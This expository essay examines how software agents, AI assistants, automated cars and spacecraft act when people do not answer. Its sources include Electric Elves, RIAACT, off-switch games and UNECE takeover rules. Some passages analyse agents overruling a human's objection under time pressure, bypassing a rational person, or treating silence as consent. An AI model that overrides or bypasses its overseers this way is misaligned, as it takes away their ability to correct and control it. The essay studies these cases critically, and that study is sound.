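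Scerri and colleagues describe how the program might handle one meeting. In the first state the policy's action is "ask", so Friday hands its user the decision about attending, and an answer would settle it. If the user doesn't answer, their location and the time may lead to a state where the best action is "wait", and Friday does nothing. If the meeting then reaches a third state, the action is "delay 15", and Friday postpones the meeting by 15 minutes on its own. This strategy is written HD, a handover followed by a postponement.

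The earlier Friday would have had to guess after five minutes whether its user was coming. By postponing, Friday now leaves that decision to the user, but it decides alone that everyone else will wait.

Wang and colleagues use a closely related method, with far fewer states, for AI agents that search for missing facts. For each task, they record how much independent work remains, how many searches have failed, and whether the question is unasked, pending or resolved. The number of failed searches summarises everything the agent has learned from searching, so they need no other record of the searches. A task with five units of work and at most five searches needs no more than 108 states. Conditions in the model are the same in every period, so the states don't need to include the time. Friday's program had to include it, because five minutes of silence means something different an hour before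 a meeting than it does after the meeting has begun.

### The improved Electric Elves

Ten people in the research group used the improved system between June and December 2000, usually with five to ten Fridays running at once. The Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings, fewer than 20 for some users and more than 250 for others. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed, including regular meetings cancelled when someone was travelling. Friday usually made at least half of these delays itself, and users made the rest by hand.

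The Fridays also ran auctions to choose speakers for seven research talks. The Fridays chose five of the speakers and people chose the other two, one of whom was a visitor. The auctions worked even when people did not respond. Nine people could bid, and a Friday once picked a speaker after only four bids had arrived.

According to Scerri and colleagues, the new system never repeated any of the four serious failures. They attribute this to a large penalty for wrong cancellations, which made Friday ask before cancelling an important meeting, and to Friday's ability to postpone and give the user more time instead of guessing when its own judgment was poor. The remaining mistakes were mostly small, such as asking the user a few minutes too early.

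People also changed their behavior. The group sent very few emails about late meetings, because the Fridays passed on the news. Some users began to arrive a minute or two early in case their Friday decided they were late and delayed the meeting. Others disliked having their location posted on a web page all day. *Electric Elves*, the 2008 retrospective, reports that the project also led to important observations about privacy and office social norms.

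These results are encouraging but don't measure how much the new method helped. The users all belonged to one research group and included the system's builders, who knew how it worked and could put up with its faults. No comparable group kept the old version or worked without Fridays over the same months. Scerri and colleagues do not report how often the old version failed, so nobody can calculate an improvement. Even if the users noticed every serious error, 700 meetings without one are statistically consistent with a true error rate of up to about one in 230. The records do show that an agent could follow multi-step plans for months in a working office without doing obvious damage, which the earlier version had not managed.

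### When complicated plans help

To see whether such plans would be useful elsewhere, Scerri and colleagues also examined the length of the best plans in their randomly generated situations, where the effects and drawbacks of a postponement varied too. About 70% of the best plans had more than one transfer-of-control action. The longest plans usually had fewer than eight actions, even with as many as 25 decision-makers. Plans varied most when the harm from waiting grew at a moderate rate, and many of those plans included several handovers and several postponements.

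The 70% may not hold for real offices, because the penalty for waiting grew exponentially in all these situations, and exponential growth favors taking a decision back.

In another set of calculations, Scerri and colleagues varied the penalty for postponing a meeting and counted the states in which Friday's policy was to ask its user. The count was highest at intermediate penalties, a result they had not seen reported before. When the penalty is very small, Friday can delay the meeting without much risk, so it doesn't need to ask. When the penalty is very large, Friday can confidently decide against postponing, and it more often announces that its user is not coming. In between, the right choice depends on what the user intends to do, so asking is most useful.

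The same thing happened when the value of the other participants' time was varied. When that time has little value, a wrong guess does little harm, so Friday has little reason to ask. When it is very valuable, Friday cannot risk a slow reply and acts alone even though its judgment is poor. Raising the stakes can therefore make an agent ask less, which is worrying for anyone who expects it to consult people about the most important decisions.

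The calculations count states in a policy, and some states arise far more often than others, so the counts do not show how often a user would receive questions. In a further test, Friday asked less as the average reply time increased. The change was fairly sudden because the difference in quality between Friday's decisions and its user's was similar in many states, and the expected harm from waiting exceeded that difference at about the same reply time.

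### When the person and the agent disagree

Friday's program treated every answer as correct and divided time into steps, and both assumptions cause trouble in an emergency. In earlier simulations of a city on fire, a human commander's advice sometimes made a team of software agents perform worse. A commander may understand the whole situation better than the agents do but not know exactly where each fire engine is. Schurr, Marecki and Tambe (2008), in *RIAACT*, conclude that agents should neither accept nor reject human decisions blindly. Their planning method allows for disagreement and treats time as continuous.

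If time is divided into long steps, an agent may miss the moment when it should act, but short steps create too many states to plan quickly. Schurr and colleagues therefore keep time out of the states. Each state records who has the decision, whether they have made it, and whether the other side agrees. For each state, the program calculates how the value of every available action changes continuously as the deadline approaches. Because the duration of each action is uncertain, the program uses a probability distribution to describe it.

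Either side can transfer the decision, make it or carry it out. If they disagree, they can also try to resolve the disagreement, which leads to a better result if they finish in time. The team receives the reward only if it carries out the decision before the deadline, so it must judge whether a better decision is worth the wait, just as it must when a request goes unanswered.

In one example, resolving a disagreement takes nine seconds on average, with a standard deviation of five. If the human has the decision and more than 3.6 seconds remain, the human should make it. Otherwise, the decision should go to the agents, which decide faster but less well. If the agents have decided and the human objects, the agents should try to resolve the disagreement when at least 14.8 seconds remain. With less time, they should carry out the decision, overruling the human because there is too little time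 to discuss the objection.

Schurr and colleagues then tested the method in the disaster simulator DEFACTO, with six fire-engine agents and a simulated human. In each run, the human had made a decision that the agents disputed, and 8.7 seconds remained before the fires spread out of control. The agents either always accepted the decision, always rejected it, or used RIAACT to choose between carrying it out and trying to resolve the disagreement. The researchers set the chance that an objection was useful at 50% and tried five distributions for the time needed to resolve a disagreement.

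RIAACT saved more buildings than either fixed rule, averaged over 50 runs, but its advantage shrank as disagreements took longer. If disagreements take three seconds on average, with a standard deviation of one, the team will almost always resolve them within 8.7 seconds. With an average of 12 seconds and a standard deviation of two, the chance is only about 5%. RIAACT's advantage was smallest in that case, though still statistically significant (p = 0.016). With the same average but a standard deviation of six seconds, the chance is about 29%, so an agent that knows only the average can misjudge whether to wait.

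Simulating the human let the researchers repeat the test many times, but they had to choose how long a discussion would take and how often the agents would be right. The results show that planning helps when an agent has these figures, but the study did not test whether a real fire commander could resolve a disagreement with six software agents in nine seconds, or whether agents could accurately estimate how reliable their own objections were.

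This version of RIAACT also has to wait for an action to finish once it has chosen it. If the human starts to decide with ten seconds left and is still thinking when 3.6 seconds remain, the policy cannot take the decision back. In 2009 the same researchers published a fuller version that lets the team interrupt actions partway through. An agent using it can first give the person time to think, then change its plan if they take too long. This brings back the timeout, but in a form that depends on everything else the agent knows.

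### What AI agents would need

Mirsky and colleagues suggest applying these methods to modern AI agents. Their paper is part of a report by the Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems (AAMAS) research community, published in November 2026. They say the models must first account for uncertain tool outcomes, reversibility, permissions and human availability.

The general model behind Friday's program sets the probability that a postponement works to 1. This transition probability is lower if the tool can fail. An AI agent that tells a calendar service to move a meeting might get an error or a false report of success. It then does not know which state it is in, although an ordinary Markov decision process assumes that it does. Researchers can extend the method so that the agent assigns probabilities to several possible states, but this makes the calculations much harder.

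If an action can be undone, acting first can be a better way to buy time than waiting. Suppose the agent in the invented example decides at once, and the person can undo its decision at any time in the next three hours for a result worth 80 points. If the person responds as quickly as before and always corrects the decision, the average result is 0.950 × 80 + 0.050 × (−200), or about 66 points, compared with 46 if the agent postpones the decision for three hours. But this works only if the person notices what the agent has done and the action really can be undone. An agent that is wrong about either may do serious harm.

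Permissions limit which actions an agent may consider. Users of Friday could set such limits, and Mirsky and colleagues want people to be able to limit an AI agent's tools, resources and range of tasks without listing every action. They also say that an agent should stay within the limits its user has chosen, even as it gains autonomy.

Human availability includes having the time, background and expertise to make a decision. Mirsky and colleagues point out that passing a decision to someone who lacks any of these achieves little. In the model's terms, that person's response rate may be high while their decision quality is low. An agent that measured only how fast people reply could learn to prefer someone who approves everything immediately.

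They also recommend that agent software keep a record of who is responsible for what, and of any unfinished commitments, so that after a failure the software coordinates with the people involved instead of calling the language model again. The paper does not test these proposals. Anyone who builds such a system will also need probabilities and values. Friday made only four kinds of decision, and its designers could write down the possible states for each, but a general-purpose assistant meets new kinds of decision all the time. Mirsky and colleagues think language models could help supply the structured knowledge that engineers had to write for older systems, but someone would still have to check it.

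## What can an agent conclude from silence?

To decide how long to wait, an agent has to estimate how likely a reply is, and silence can change that estimate. Scerri and colleagues assume a constant response rate in their worked cases, so the estimate stays the same however long the silence lasts. This is reasonable if the user is certainly there. But a silent user may also be away, busy, undecided, unaware of the question, or content with the agent's proposal. The agent can estimate how likely each of these is.

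### How silence changes the estimate

Suppose a person is present with a probability of 80% and, when present, replies after five minutes on average. If they are absent, no reply will come in time. Out of 100 such requests, 80 reach someone who is present. After five silent minutes about 29 of those 80 are still unanswered, and so are all 20 requests to absent people. The chance that a silent person is present is therefore 29 out of 49, or about 60%. In general, after t silent minutes,

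P(present | silence) = 0.8e^(−t/5) / (0.8e^(−t/5) + 0.2).

The chance that the person is present falls to 35% after ten minutes of silence and 7% after twenty. These figures come from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

The agent should therefore give up sooner. In the first invented example, the person's decision is worth 100 points, the agent's is worth 40, and waiting t minutes loses t²/2 points. The best timeout was 12 minutes, with each extra minute gaining 12 points because the person was certain to be there. If the person may be absent, each extra minute gains 12 points multiplied by the chance that they are there, while the loss per minute is still t. The gain and loss are equal after about 6.3 minutes, which becomes the best timeout. An agent that ignored the possible absence and kept the 12-minute timeout would average 55 points instead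 of 63.

An agent that is unsure whether the person is present may also need a timeout it would not otherwise need. Suppose each minute of waiting loses 6 points. If the agent knows the person is present, it should never take the decision back. If the chance that the person is present starts at 80%, the agent should take the decision back after about seven minutes, when that chance has dropped to 50%.

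How much an agent can learn from silence depends on the channel. The next table applies the same formula to the average reply times in the Electric Elves, again starting from an 80% chance that the user is reachable.

| Request | Average reply time | Chance that the user is reachable after ten silent minutes | Silence needed to lower the chance to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialog box on the office computer | 5 minutes | 35% | 7 minutes |
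| Message to a handheld device | 1 hour | 77% | 83 minutes |
| Invitation to give a talk | 2 days | 80% | 2.8 days |

Ten minutes of silence is strong evidence that someone at an office computer is not about to answer, but almost no evidence of this for someone on a handheld device. An agent that applied the office figure to both would give up on handheld users who were about to answer.

These figures assume that an absent person stays absent. Wang and colleagues instead assume that the person's chance of being available stays the same however long the silence lasts. Their assumption suits someone who checks on several agents between other duties, while the first suits someone who has gone home. Most absences probably fall between the two.

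### Busy, absent or never notified

An agent that considers only whether the person is present or absent may still choose the wrong remedy. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the person is free and replies after five minutes on average, a 30% chance that they are busy and take half an hour, and a 20% chance that the request never reached them.

| Silence so far | Free | Busy | Never notified |
|---|---|---|---|
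| None | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 10 minutes | 14% | 45% | 41% |
| 30 minutes | under 1% | 35% | 64% |
| 1 hour | 0% | 17% | 83% |

If a person has not answered after ten minutes, they are most likely busy, and a reminder would interrupt them. After half an hour, the request most likely did not reach them, so the agent should try another channel.

Failed delivery is common enough that an agent should consider it when a person does not answer. Health researchers often send people short questions throughout the day, a method called ecological momentary assessment, and their records show how many questions arrive. *Longitudinal User Engagement with Microinteraction Ecological Momentary Assessment (μEMA)* (Ponnada, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analysed up to a year of data from each of 177 young adults, who answered single questions on a smartwatch and longer surveys on a phone. By its count, about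 57% of the unanswered watch questions never reached the wearer, often because the watch was off, saving energy or set to do-not-disturb. On phones, the share was about 27%. These figures exclude days on which a device malfunctioned.

Confirmation of delivery is therefore useful evidence. Participants answered 63% of all scheduled watch questions but 80% of those that arrived. A read receipt is even better. In the invented example, a receipt after five minutes would show that the person is present and raise the best timeout from 6.3 minutes back to 12. Waiting longer would be a mistake if the person had opened the message, put it aside and forgotten it. With a button for "seen, I'll answer by three", the person could tell the agent when to expect an answer, though this takes a little more effort.

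Other clues come from what the person is doing. *Understanding Longitudinal Ecological Momentary Assessment Completion* (Prochnow, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined the phone surveys from the same project. If the phone's screen was on when a survey arrived, the odds of completing it were 3.4 times as high. For someone who completes 77% of surveys with the screen off, that would mean about 92% with it on. The odds were about 40% lower at sports facilities, restaurants and shops, 22% lower when the person was travelling, and 15% lower after the person had reported more stress. An agent may therefore get fewer answers when its user is under most pressure.

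Most such clues are weak. *Understanding the Relationship Between Ecological Momentary Assessment Methods, Sensed Behavior, and Responsiveness* (Cook, Walker and colleagues, 2025) combined nine studies with 454 people and about 146,000 prompts, of which people answered 80%. Time spent at home had a correlation of only 0.17 with answering, which accounts for about 3% of the variation. Being close to a change of activity had a correlation of 0.12, and the level of physical activity 0.05. This last correlation was positive, whereas *Do delayed responses introduce bias in ecological momentary assessment?* reports that people missed more prompts when they were more active than usual. Response rates in the nine studies ranged from 54% to 92%, so the participants and the questions may matter more than sensor readings.

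All these participants had agreed to answer routine questions about themselves, and most were paid for it. People may respond differently when an agent asks them to make a considered decision, so the studies are better evidence about which clues an agent should collect than about which probabilities it should use.

### Forecasting when someone will return

An agent can also learn from one person's habits. *Coordinate* (Horvitz, Koch and colleagues, 2013) describes two Microsoft Research programs that did this. The earlier one, Priorities, forwarded urgent email to a user's mobile device, at first only after the user had been away from the computer for a fixed time. A later version used the user's past absences to estimate how long the current one would last, given the time already away, the time of day, the day of the week and the calendar. If the user was, say, at least 85% likely to stay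 away for a chosen period, it could forward the message at once instead of holding it for half an hour. When too few past absences matched, it included less similar ones. A few weeks of records were enough for useful forecasts.

Coordinate added data from several devices and learned how to interpret the calendar. To test the calendar predictions, one user labelled 659 appointments from October 2001 to March 2002, noting which ones they had attended and how interruptible they had been (low, medium or high). The program learned from the first 559 and predicted the last 100. It was right about attendance 92% of the time and about interruptibility 81% of the time. The user had attended 64% of all the appointments and rated half of them "low", so always guessing the most common answer would have been right about 64% of the time for attendance and 50% for interruptibility.

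The user missed more than a third of the appointments in the calendar, so an agent that treats a calendar entry as proof of absence will often be wrong. Coordinate instead made one forecast assuming the user attends and another assuming they don't, then averaged the two, weighted by the chance of attendance. A calendar can also help explain silence. If the user is probably in a meeting until two o'clock, the agent should expect silence at half past one and not take it as a sign that the message was lost.

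The test involved a single user, and with 100 cases the true accuracy for attendance could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 96%. It did not measure how well Coordinate predicted when a user would return. Only the research team had used the program when Horvitz and colleagues described it.

Recent systems often predict something narrower. *HeadRoom* (2026) estimates separately how available a person's sight and hearing are, so that a wearable device can choose between a visual alert and a sound. People detected alerts more slowly when their estimated availability was lower, but the test did not ask them to decide anything. *PersoNo* (2025) predicts whether a notification in a mixed-reality headset is urgent for the user. Its general model was 67% accurate, and versions adapted to individual users reached up to 81.5%. This improvement gives some support for learning from each person separately,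 as Coordinate did.

A person may also be present but unwilling to help. The robot in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) keeps a running estimate of how likely its human partner is to help. In one trial it explained that it couldn't use scissors, the person agreed to its next two requests, and the estimate rose to 0.8. The robot relies too much on the person if the estimate is too high, but if it is too low, the robot attempts steps it does badly and more tasks fail. Mirsky and colleagues recommend that agents record such beliefs about people explicitly, with the evidence and uncertainty, so that they can be checked and revised. An agent that decides after one afternoon of silence that someone won't help may never ask them again, and then it cannot discover its mistake.

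### Whether silence can count as consent

Some people stay silent because they are happy with what the agent proposes. But silence is evidence of this only if people are more likely to reply when they object.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce what it intends to do and wait. If it waits, a person can switch it off or let it go ahead. The robot's goal is to benefit the person, but it is unsure of U, the value of the action to them. Switching off is worth 0. A rational person who knows U will stop the robot whenever U is negative, so if nobody stops it, the action must be good. Compared with the better of its other two options, waiting therefore gains

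Δ = min{P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]},

where E stands for the average value. The first quantity is the benefit that the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting at once. Suppose the action is worth +10 with a probability of 0.6 and −20 with a probability of 0.4. The quantities are then 6 and 8, so waiting gains 6 points. As long as both good and bad outcomes are possible, the gain is always positive.

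This depends on the person choosing according to U. If the person's choice is unrelated to U, waiting is never better than the better of the other two options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch. An absent person "allows" every action, good or bad, so a robot that announces its plan to an empty room and then proceeds has only delayed its action.

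The game assumes that someone is watching. Suppose instead that a person who would judge the action correctly is watching with probability q. The agent can interpret silence in two ways:

- **Silence means yes.** A watching person stops bad actions, so the result is worth 6 on average. If nobody is watching, the agent acts regardless, for an average of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Overall this rule is worth 6q − 2(1 − q), or 8q − 2.
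- **Silence means no.** A watching person approves good actions, which is again worth 6. If nobody is watching, nothing happens. This rule is worth 6q.

Silence should mean no here, unless someone is certain to be watching, in which case the two rules are equally good. But if the chance of harm is 0.2 instead of 0.4, an unsupervised action is worth +4 on average. "Silence means yes" is then worth 4 + 4q and "silence means no" is worth 8q, so "silence means yes" is better unless q = 1.

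In both cases the difference between the rules is (1 − q) multiplied by the average value of acting unsupervised. The chance that someone is watching therefore affects how much the choice matters, but not which rule is better. Treating silence as a yes is better only if the action would do harm less than a third of the time, and the agent can easily misjudge this. Suppose q is 0.2 and the agent puts the chance of harm at 0.2 when it is really 0.4. It will treat silence as a yes and expect 4.8 points, but it will average −0.4, while the other rule would average 1.2.

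The opposite mistake loses more on average. An agent that puts the chance of harm at 0.4 when it is 0.2 will treat silence as a no and get 1.6 points instead of 4.8. Still, a late yes may recover some of the lost points, whereas the agent may be unable to undo a harmful action. If the possible harm were −200 points instead of −20, the agent should treat silence as a no unless the chance of harm were below about 0.05.

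### Both sides need to know the rule

The calculation also assumes that the person knows how the agent will interpret silence. Someone who believes that silence means yes will speak up only to object, and someone who believes that it means no will speak up only to approve. With the original numbers, the four combinations are worth:

| The person believes that | The agent treats silence as yes | The agent treats silence as no |
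|---|---|---|
| Silence means yes | 8q − 2 | 0 |
| Silence means no | −2 | 6q |

If the person and the agent disagree about the rule, it makes no difference whether anyone is watching. In the bottom left cell, a person who dislikes the plan stays silent, confident that the agent won't act on it, but the agent goes ahead.

The agent can avoid this by asking for an explicit yes or no. Anyone watching then answers either way, so silence is evidence only about whether they are there. But people have to reply even when they are content.

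It is also easy to overestimate q, because the person must receive the request, notice it, understand it and respond in time. Allowing more time for objections helps only up to a point. If the person has an 80% chance of being present and replies after five minutes on average, waiting ten minutes gives them a 69% chance to object, and no waiting period can raise this above 80%.

Even someone looking at the screen may not notice or understand what the agent is doing. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who use AI agents every day. Ten said they often watched the agent work to catch errors, but most found its record of its reasoning hard to follow. One, who could not judge what the agent was doing, said "I basically trust it." Another often missed the moment when the agent finished, even while watching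 for it. Eleven of the 12 switched to other work while they waited, and seven turned to their phone or social media. The sample is small and comes from one company, but the interviews give several reasons for silence other than agreement.

### When the person knows only part of the story

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant about the action. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, consider what happens when the person and the agent each know something the other does not. In their example, an agent has code that will delete files for a person. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows whether the code was written for 1.0 (legacy) or 2.0 (modern). All four combinations are equally likely.

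| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits for a decision, the person does best by allowing the code on version 2.0 and stopping it on version 1.0, which earns 1 point on average. Someone with version 2.0 will therefore sometimes allow legacy code that fails, so the agent cannot infer that the action is good from the person's rational choice to allow it.

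Without telling the person which kind of code it has, the agent does best by running legacy code without asking and waiting only when the code is modern. This plan is worth 1.75 on average. An agent that shares the person's goals can therefore have a reason to bypass a perfectly rational person. But if the agent can say which kind of code it has, the person can make the right choice every time, which raises the average to 2. A request that includes the relevant facts thus does better than always waiting or sometimes acting alone.

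Partial improvements have less predictable effects. Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person more information, or allowing limited communication, can mean that the agent defers less under the best plan. Their model has a single step, a rational person and no penalty for asking, so it does not cover late replies or an agent that has to guess whether anyone is there.

Both games are about whether an action is likely to turn out well, not whether the agent has permission. When an agent asks for approval, silence does not give it permission, but the user can give permission in advance, for example by saying "book the usual hotel unless I object by noon." The permission then comes from that instruction and covers only what the instruction covers. If the usual hotel is full, the user's silence at noon does not authorise the agent to book a different one.

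## What should happen when time runs out and nobody can take over?

In the examples so far, an agent that stops waiting has to make the decision itself, even if it decides badly. A safe fallback, such as stopping a car, gives it another option.

The agent should wait less when it has a good fallback, because giving up does less harm. In the worst case of the invented example, where replies take an hour on average, the agent's best plan was worth −188. If the agent can enter a fallback worth 0 instead of deciding, each minute of waiting gains 100/60, or about 1.7 points, because the person's decision is worth 100. Under the stopping rule, the agent should then give up after 1.7 minutes, which raises the average result to about 1.

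Some fallbacks also stop the harm from growing and leave the decision open, so they work like an indefinite postponement. If such a fallback lowers the value of the result by 20 points and the person eventually decides, the result is worth 80 points however long they take.

These figures assume that the agent can reach the fallback and that little goes wrong once it is there. Designers of cars, spacecraft and drones have had to check both assumptions.

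### A car that asks its driver to take over

An automated lane keeping system drives a car along a motorway while the driver stays in the seat in case the system needs help. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes international rules for approving vehicles, and its *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers these systems at speeds up to 130 km/h. The United Nations lists 57 parties to the regulation, including the European Union and Japan. The timings below took effect in January 2023. A later supplement, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025), mainly concerns lane changes and the wording about engine starts.

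The car has to find out whether the driver is available before it needs them to take over. It checks that the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened, and it looks for signs of alertness such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. If fewer than two kinds of sign have confirmed in the last 30 seconds that the driver is available, the car must treat the driver as unavailable and give a warning. The car must ask the driver to take over if the warning continues for 15 seconds, or if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt.

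The request to take over, or "transition demand", then follows a fixed sequence.

| Time since the request | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| At once | Give a visual warning with a sound or vibration, suspend any entertainment on its screens, and keep driving |
| Within 4 seconds | Make the warning stronger and include vibration, unless the car is stationary |
| After at least 10 seconds | If the driver has not responded, turn on the hazard lights and begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which brings the car to a stop |
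| During the manoeuvre | Aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s², and let the driver take over |
| After stopping | Switch the system off, leave the hazard lights on, and stay put until the driver moves the car |

The ten seconds are a minimum, so that the driver has time to respond. Waiting this long is usually safe because the car can still drive itself. If the car or the system has a severe failure, the car might not be able to do so, and it may begin the manoeuvre immediately.

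When the car knows in advance that it will need the driver, for example at a motorway exit, it must ask early enough to stop before the exit if nobody responds. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres while it waits ten seconds for a response, and braking at 4 m/s² takes another 160 metres. The car must ask at least 520 metres before the exit, and earlier if it brakes more gently or needs to change lanes. The designer works backward from the fallback to find the latest moment for the request. The first Fridays instead handed over the decision and dealt with silence only when the time ran out.

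The driver can take over at any point in the sequence. They can steer firmly enough to override the system, or hold the wheel while braking or accelerating. They can also switch the system off with its own control, which must be protected against accidental use. Once the car has asked the driver to take over, taking hold of the wheel is enough if the car confirms that they are attentive, for example from where they are looking. A driver who presses the brake without holding the wheel slows the car, but the system stays on and must ask them to take over.

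These conditions prevent a gap in which neither the car nor the driver is driving. Unlike a Friday agent that handed over a decision by email, the lane keeping system keeps driving until there is evidence that the driver has accepted control.

A car may take nearly a minute to begin stopping after its driver falls asleep. If the driver last showed signs of alertness just before falling asleep, the car may take 30 seconds to classify them as unavailable, warn them for 15 seconds, and then wait at least ten more before it begins to stop. In 55 seconds at 130 km/h, it travels about two kilometres. This delay is acceptable only if the car can drive that far safely without anyone's help.

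### When the driver is supposed to be watching

Many more cars have systems that steer and control speed but still need the driver to watch the road. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers these driver assistance systems. Under its original text, the system must detect when the driver has stopped paying attention. It does not hand over the driving task, because the driver remains responsible throughout.

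If the driver looks away for five seconds at more than 10 km/h, the system must ask them to look back at the road. If they still do not look back, it must strengthen the warning within another three seconds, and within five seconds after that it must tell them to take control. If the driver takes their hands off the wheel, the system must warn them after five seconds, or after ten if their eyes are on the road, and strengthen the warning within another ten seconds.

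| | Automated lane keeping | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Who drives | The car, with the driver on call | The driver, with the car's help |
| Stronger warning | Within 4 seconds of the request | Within 3 seconds of the first warning about eyes, or 10 seconds about hands |
| Start of the stop if nobody responds | No earlier than 10 seconds after the request | No later than 10 seconds after the first stronger warning |

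The regulations require an automated car to give the driver *at least* ten seconds to respond, because it can drive safely in the meantime and a needless stop on a motorway is dangerous. They let an assisted car wait *at most* ten seconds after the stronger warning, because nobody is reliably watching the road. If the driver of an assisted car looks away and never looks back, the car will therefore start to stop within 18 seconds. In terms of the stopping rule, the harm from waiting grows slowly in the automated car and quickly in the assisted one.

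An assisted car may also propose a lane change and ask the driver to confirm it. If the driver does not reply, the car must stay in its lane. This is consistent with eventually stopping the car when the driver does not respond, because a car can usually continue safely without changing lanes but cannot safely keep going while the driver is inattentive.

The boundary between assisted and automated driving is moving. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) describes adopted amendments that let some assisted cars start manoeuvres themselves or skip the requests to hold the wheel. GlobalAutoRegs also lists further changes that a UNECE task force proposed in April 2026, including driving without these requests at up to 130 km/h on motorway-like roads. It reports that Norway's representative had reservations about such extensions because they may bring assistance systems too close to automated ones. As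 assisted cars do more alone, their drivers may behave more like people on call, even though the cars still depend on constant supervision.

### Taking the wheel is quicker than driving well

Checks under the takeover rules can show where a driver's hands and eyes are, but it is harder to tell whether the driver understands the traffic. In *Is Take-Over Time All That Matters?* (2016), Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf tested 79 people in a driving simulator. While the car drove itself, some wrote an email, read the news or watched a video, and a control group had no other task. Everyone then had to take over in non-critical situations.

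The distracted drivers put their hands back on the wheel as quickly as the control group. But those who had been reading or watching a video then drifted about 8 to 9 centimetres farther from the centre of the lane on average. The difference is small, since a typical car has about 85 centimetres to spare on each side, and it doesn't show that the drivers were in danger. Still, it shows that drivers can respond promptly without paying full attention, which might do more harm in heavy traffic than it did here.

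People also vary a great deal in how long they take to respond. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to take over without time pressure, and they took between about 2 and 26 seconds. The slowest would presumably respond faster in a real emergency, but a system designed for the average driver would still give some people too little time.

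After taking over, drivers need more time before they can drive acceptably. TinyFish, a company that builds AI agents, cites a 2026 systematic review that puts this extra time at two to three times the response time, but it doesn't name the review, so the figure needs caution. If it is right, a driver who takes the wheel after five seconds needs another 10 to 15 seconds to drive acceptably, or 15 to 20 in total. The car might therefore give up control before its driver is ready to use it.

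The rules for automated lane keeping partly allow for this. After the driver takes over, the car may keep correcting the steering while gradually reducing its help, and emergency braking must stay on. The regulation on assisted driving also acknowledges that driver monitoring cannot directly detect when someone's mind is elsewhere. TinyFish makes the same distinction for AI agents, noting that a person can click "approve" quickly without understanding what they have approved.

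In the stopping model, a person decides equally well however recently they began to look at the problem. A driver decides poorly at first and improves over several seconds. The agent should therefore ask early enough for the person to respond and for their decisions to improve. If it cannot, starting the fallback may be better than handing control to someone who has just looked up from a film.

### Doing nothing at 130 km/h

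If an agent that sends emails does nothing, an email goes unsent, but a moving car has no equally harmless way of doing nothing. If a driving system let go of the wheel at 130 km/h while the car was pointing one degree away from the direction of the road, the car would begin to leave its lane in about 1.3 seconds. This assumes a car 1.8 metres wide that starts in the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide.

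The system could also carry on as before, but that is safe only until the car reaches a situation the system cannot handle. Stopping avoids this problem, but a stationary car in a motorway lane is an obstacle. A driver approaching at 130 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 220 metres to stop. If a bend or a lorry hides the stationary car until the driver is closer than that, they must brake harder or swerve.

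Where the car stops therefore matters as much as the decision to stop. UNECE requires a lane keeping system to choose the least risky stopping place in the circumstances, which may be an emergency lane, the hard shoulder or the car's own lane. The system may operate above 60 km/h only if it can change lanes while bringing the car to a stop. Even then, traffic or a failed sensor may keep the car in its lane. A stop can also be safe for the passengers but harmful to others, as when a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 left some of Waymo's driverless taxis blocking junctions.

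These questions become more important when a car has no driver to call on. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted new rules for automated driving in general. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle security company, describes two categories, one that relies on a person to take over and one that does not. In the first, the car must check that the person is ready before it hands over, and must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition" if the person is absent or does not respond. One version of the rules was still awaiting final adoption in December. According to a United Nations notice (2026), it will take effect unless more than a fifth of the countries concerned object within six months of 30 July.

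The new rules also require manufacturers to monitor and report how their vehicles perform on the road, as UN News (2026) explains. But GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that in April the engineering association SAE pointed out a gap in the draft. Manufacturers had to report a car that failed to reach its fallback state when it needed to, but not one that reached it in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other traffic on the way. If manufacturers counted every completed stop as a success, they and the regulators could miss cases in which the fallback itself was dangerous.

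### A spacecraft that hears nothing

A spacecraft can lose contact with everyone who could help it, possibly because its own receiver has failed. Many spacecraft therefore carry a *command-loss timer*, which resets each time a valid command arrives from Earth. If the timer runs out, there may be a communications fault, so the spacecraft's computer runs a prepared routine, such as turning the antenna toward Earth or switching to a backup receiver. The spacecraft may also enter "safe mode", in which it turns off nonessential equipment and waits for instructions.

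The timer runs out whether the receiver has broken or people simply have nothing to send. In April 1978 the controllers of NASA's Voyager 2 went a week without sending it a command, so its timer ran out and the computer switched from a working receiver to the backup. The backup turned out to have a fault that kept it from following changes in radio frequency. When the computer later switched back, the main receiver soon failed for good. No command could get through for a week, until the timer ran out again and the computer returned to the backup. Engineers learned to calculate the exact frequency that the backup could pick up, and Voyager 2 has relied on that receiver ever since.

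The same routine thus exposed Voyager 2 to a fault that nobody knew about and later rescued the spacecraft by continuing to try alternatives. If the computer had switched receivers once and stayed there, the mission might have ended in 1978. The time limit is also hard to choose, because a short one causes needless switches whenever people are busy, while a long one leaves the spacecraft out of contact for longer after a real failure.

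Voyager 2 lost contact again on 21 July 2023, when controllers sent commands that accidentally turned its antenna two degrees away from Earth. NASA said the spacecraft could then neither receive commands nor send back data. It was almost 20 billion kilometres away, so a signal took 18.5 hours to reach it.

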